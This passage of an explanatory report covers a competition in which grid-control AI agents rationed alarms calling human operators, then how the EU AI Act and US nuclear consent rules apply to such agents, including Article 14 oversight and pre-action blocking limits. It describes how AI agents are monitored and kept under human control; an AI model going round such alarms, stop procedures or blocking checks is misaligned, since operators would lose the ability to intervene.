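Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. F is 1 if the agent named the right region and about 0.67 if it didn't. The paper prints the formula without the square, but its scores match only the squared version. An alarm that named the wrong region 20 minutes before a failure scored about 43. A week without a failure scored 100, and a failure without a useful alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the final result, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

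The competition attracted 100 participants. The two best agents each kept the grid running through 16 of 24 test weeks. The winner gave a useful warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right region. In most of the other failures, the alarm came just ten minutes before the collapse, often after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line.

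Even the winning agent raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, for five useful warnings. If each alarm had led to a 35-minute study, an operator would have spent more than nine hours for every failure the agent correctly predicted. The other alarms were not necessarily mistakes, because the agent may have been in real danger and then found a way out.

The winner raised fewer alarms than the runner-up because it looked further ahead. When a line was overloaded, the winner searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would solve the problem, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more quickly to overloads and had too little budget left for another alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

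In a separate experiment, the researchers found that a more capable agent's failures can be harder to predict. They added the same simple alarm rule, which checked for overloads after a line had gone out, to two agents. The rule gave a useful warning in 14 of 24 failures for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 of 24 for an expert system that corrected many problems itself. When the researchers improved the rule to also simulate the loss of further lines, the numbers rose to 21 and 13. The expert system solved the obvious problems, so the rule raised unnecessary alarms about them and missed the more complicated failures that remained. A grid operator who adopts a better agent may therefore also need a better way of deciding when to call a person.

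No real operators took part, and alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The competition shows that agents can learn to ration their requests for help, but it did not test whether a person who received a request would have prevented the failure. The budget counted only the agent's own alarms, but a real operator might be busy with a storm or a telephone call when an alarm came, even if the agent had not raised one for a week.

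### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

In the European Union, some of these systems will face binding rules under the AI Act. The Act classifies a whole AI system as high-risk based on its use, while the companies that sort actions into tiers apply the term to individual actions. An agent's classification under the Act therefore doesn't change from one command to the next.

According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. To fall into this category, an agent must both work on one of these kinds of infrastructure and be intended as a safety component.

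Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a system qualifies as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure can endanger them. Systems used only for matters unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

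Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) correctly describes the new definition as narrower than the old one, but a company can't avoid it just by calling its agent an efficiency tool. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test based on consequences can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

Applying these tests to some of the agents discussed so far gives the following results, though some are uncertain:

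| Agent's work | Listed infrastructure? | Safety component? | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing caches and restarting programs for an online shop | No | No | No |
| Repairing services at a large cloud provider | Probably | Only if a failure would endanger people or property | Usually not |
| Changing routing in a national telephone network | Probably | Possibly, if a failure could block emergency calls | Unclear |
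| Switching power lines to prevent overloads | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Setting the temperature in the resin plant | No | Probably | No, but product safety law may apply |

The payment company's agent falls outside Annex III because a failed checkout costs money but doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety. A cloud provider's agent is harder to classify. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. An agent that restarts software is quite different from a fire alarm, but its failure could endanger people if it could shut down the systems a hospital uses to treat patients. The provider may not know which customers use its service this way.

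Telephone networks are also an uncertain case. In the Rogers outage, a routing change prevented many people from calling emergency services, so people could die if an agent that can make such changes failed. A regulator could reasonably classify that agent as a safety component. The operator could reply that the agent's purpose is to manage traffic and that any danger is too indirect. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may help with such disputes, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

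A grid-control agent like those in the competition probably meets both tests. Its purpose includes preventing overloads that can damage equipment, and a wrong action could cut power to people who depend on medical devices. An agent that only advises operators might avoid the high-risk category, because the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Its provider would have to document its assessment that the agent is not high-risk before putting it on the market. The case for exemption would be weak if operators had only a few minutes to decide and usually followed the advice.

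Chemical plants aren't listed in Annex III of the AI Act, even though a mistake there can be more dangerous than one in a data centre. AI in a factory can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate. The EU has now moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

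### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output;
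- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, such as their faces. An AI agent operating a power grid could therefore switch lines without approval if an operator could understand what it was doing and intervene effectively.

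That condition is hard to meet when the agent acts faster than the operator. If a wrong switch causes a blackout within seconds, a button that reverses the command won't prevent it. The provider would have to build in limits that work before the action, such as a separate program that simulates the switch and blocks it if other lines would overload. The safe state also needs a careful definition, because an agent that stopped halfway through a sequence of switches could leave the grid in a more dangerous condition than before it started.

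The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Being aware of automation bias doesn't remove it, so the organisation would still have to measure how often its operators catch the system's errors to know whether their oversight works.

The 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 without changing its text. For the uses in Annex III, the high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are further units of the same type and model. However, existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

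Under this exemption, a grid company that installed an agent in November 2027 and never changed its design could keep using it without meeting the new requirements. If the company later replaced the agent's language model with a better one, regulators might consider this a significant change and require full compliance. The company would then have a reason to keep the older model, even if the newer one was safer.

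### Consent rules in nuclear power plants

US nuclear regulations come closer to requiring an approval step. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The rules long predate AI agents, but on a plain reading, an agent would need that consent before opening a valve that would change the reactor's power.

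A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when measurements pass set limits, and it doesn't have to wait for operators' consent. Their consent matters most for actions that could make the reactor less safe.

The resin plant could adopt the same distinction by letting the agent lower the temperature within a tested range at any time, but requiring an operator's approval to raise it above 155°C. Unnecessary cooling would reduce production somewhat, and cooling too far might spoil the resin, so the agent would still need a lower limit. A grid operator can't divide actions as clearly, because disconnecting a line protects that line but may overload neighbouring lines.
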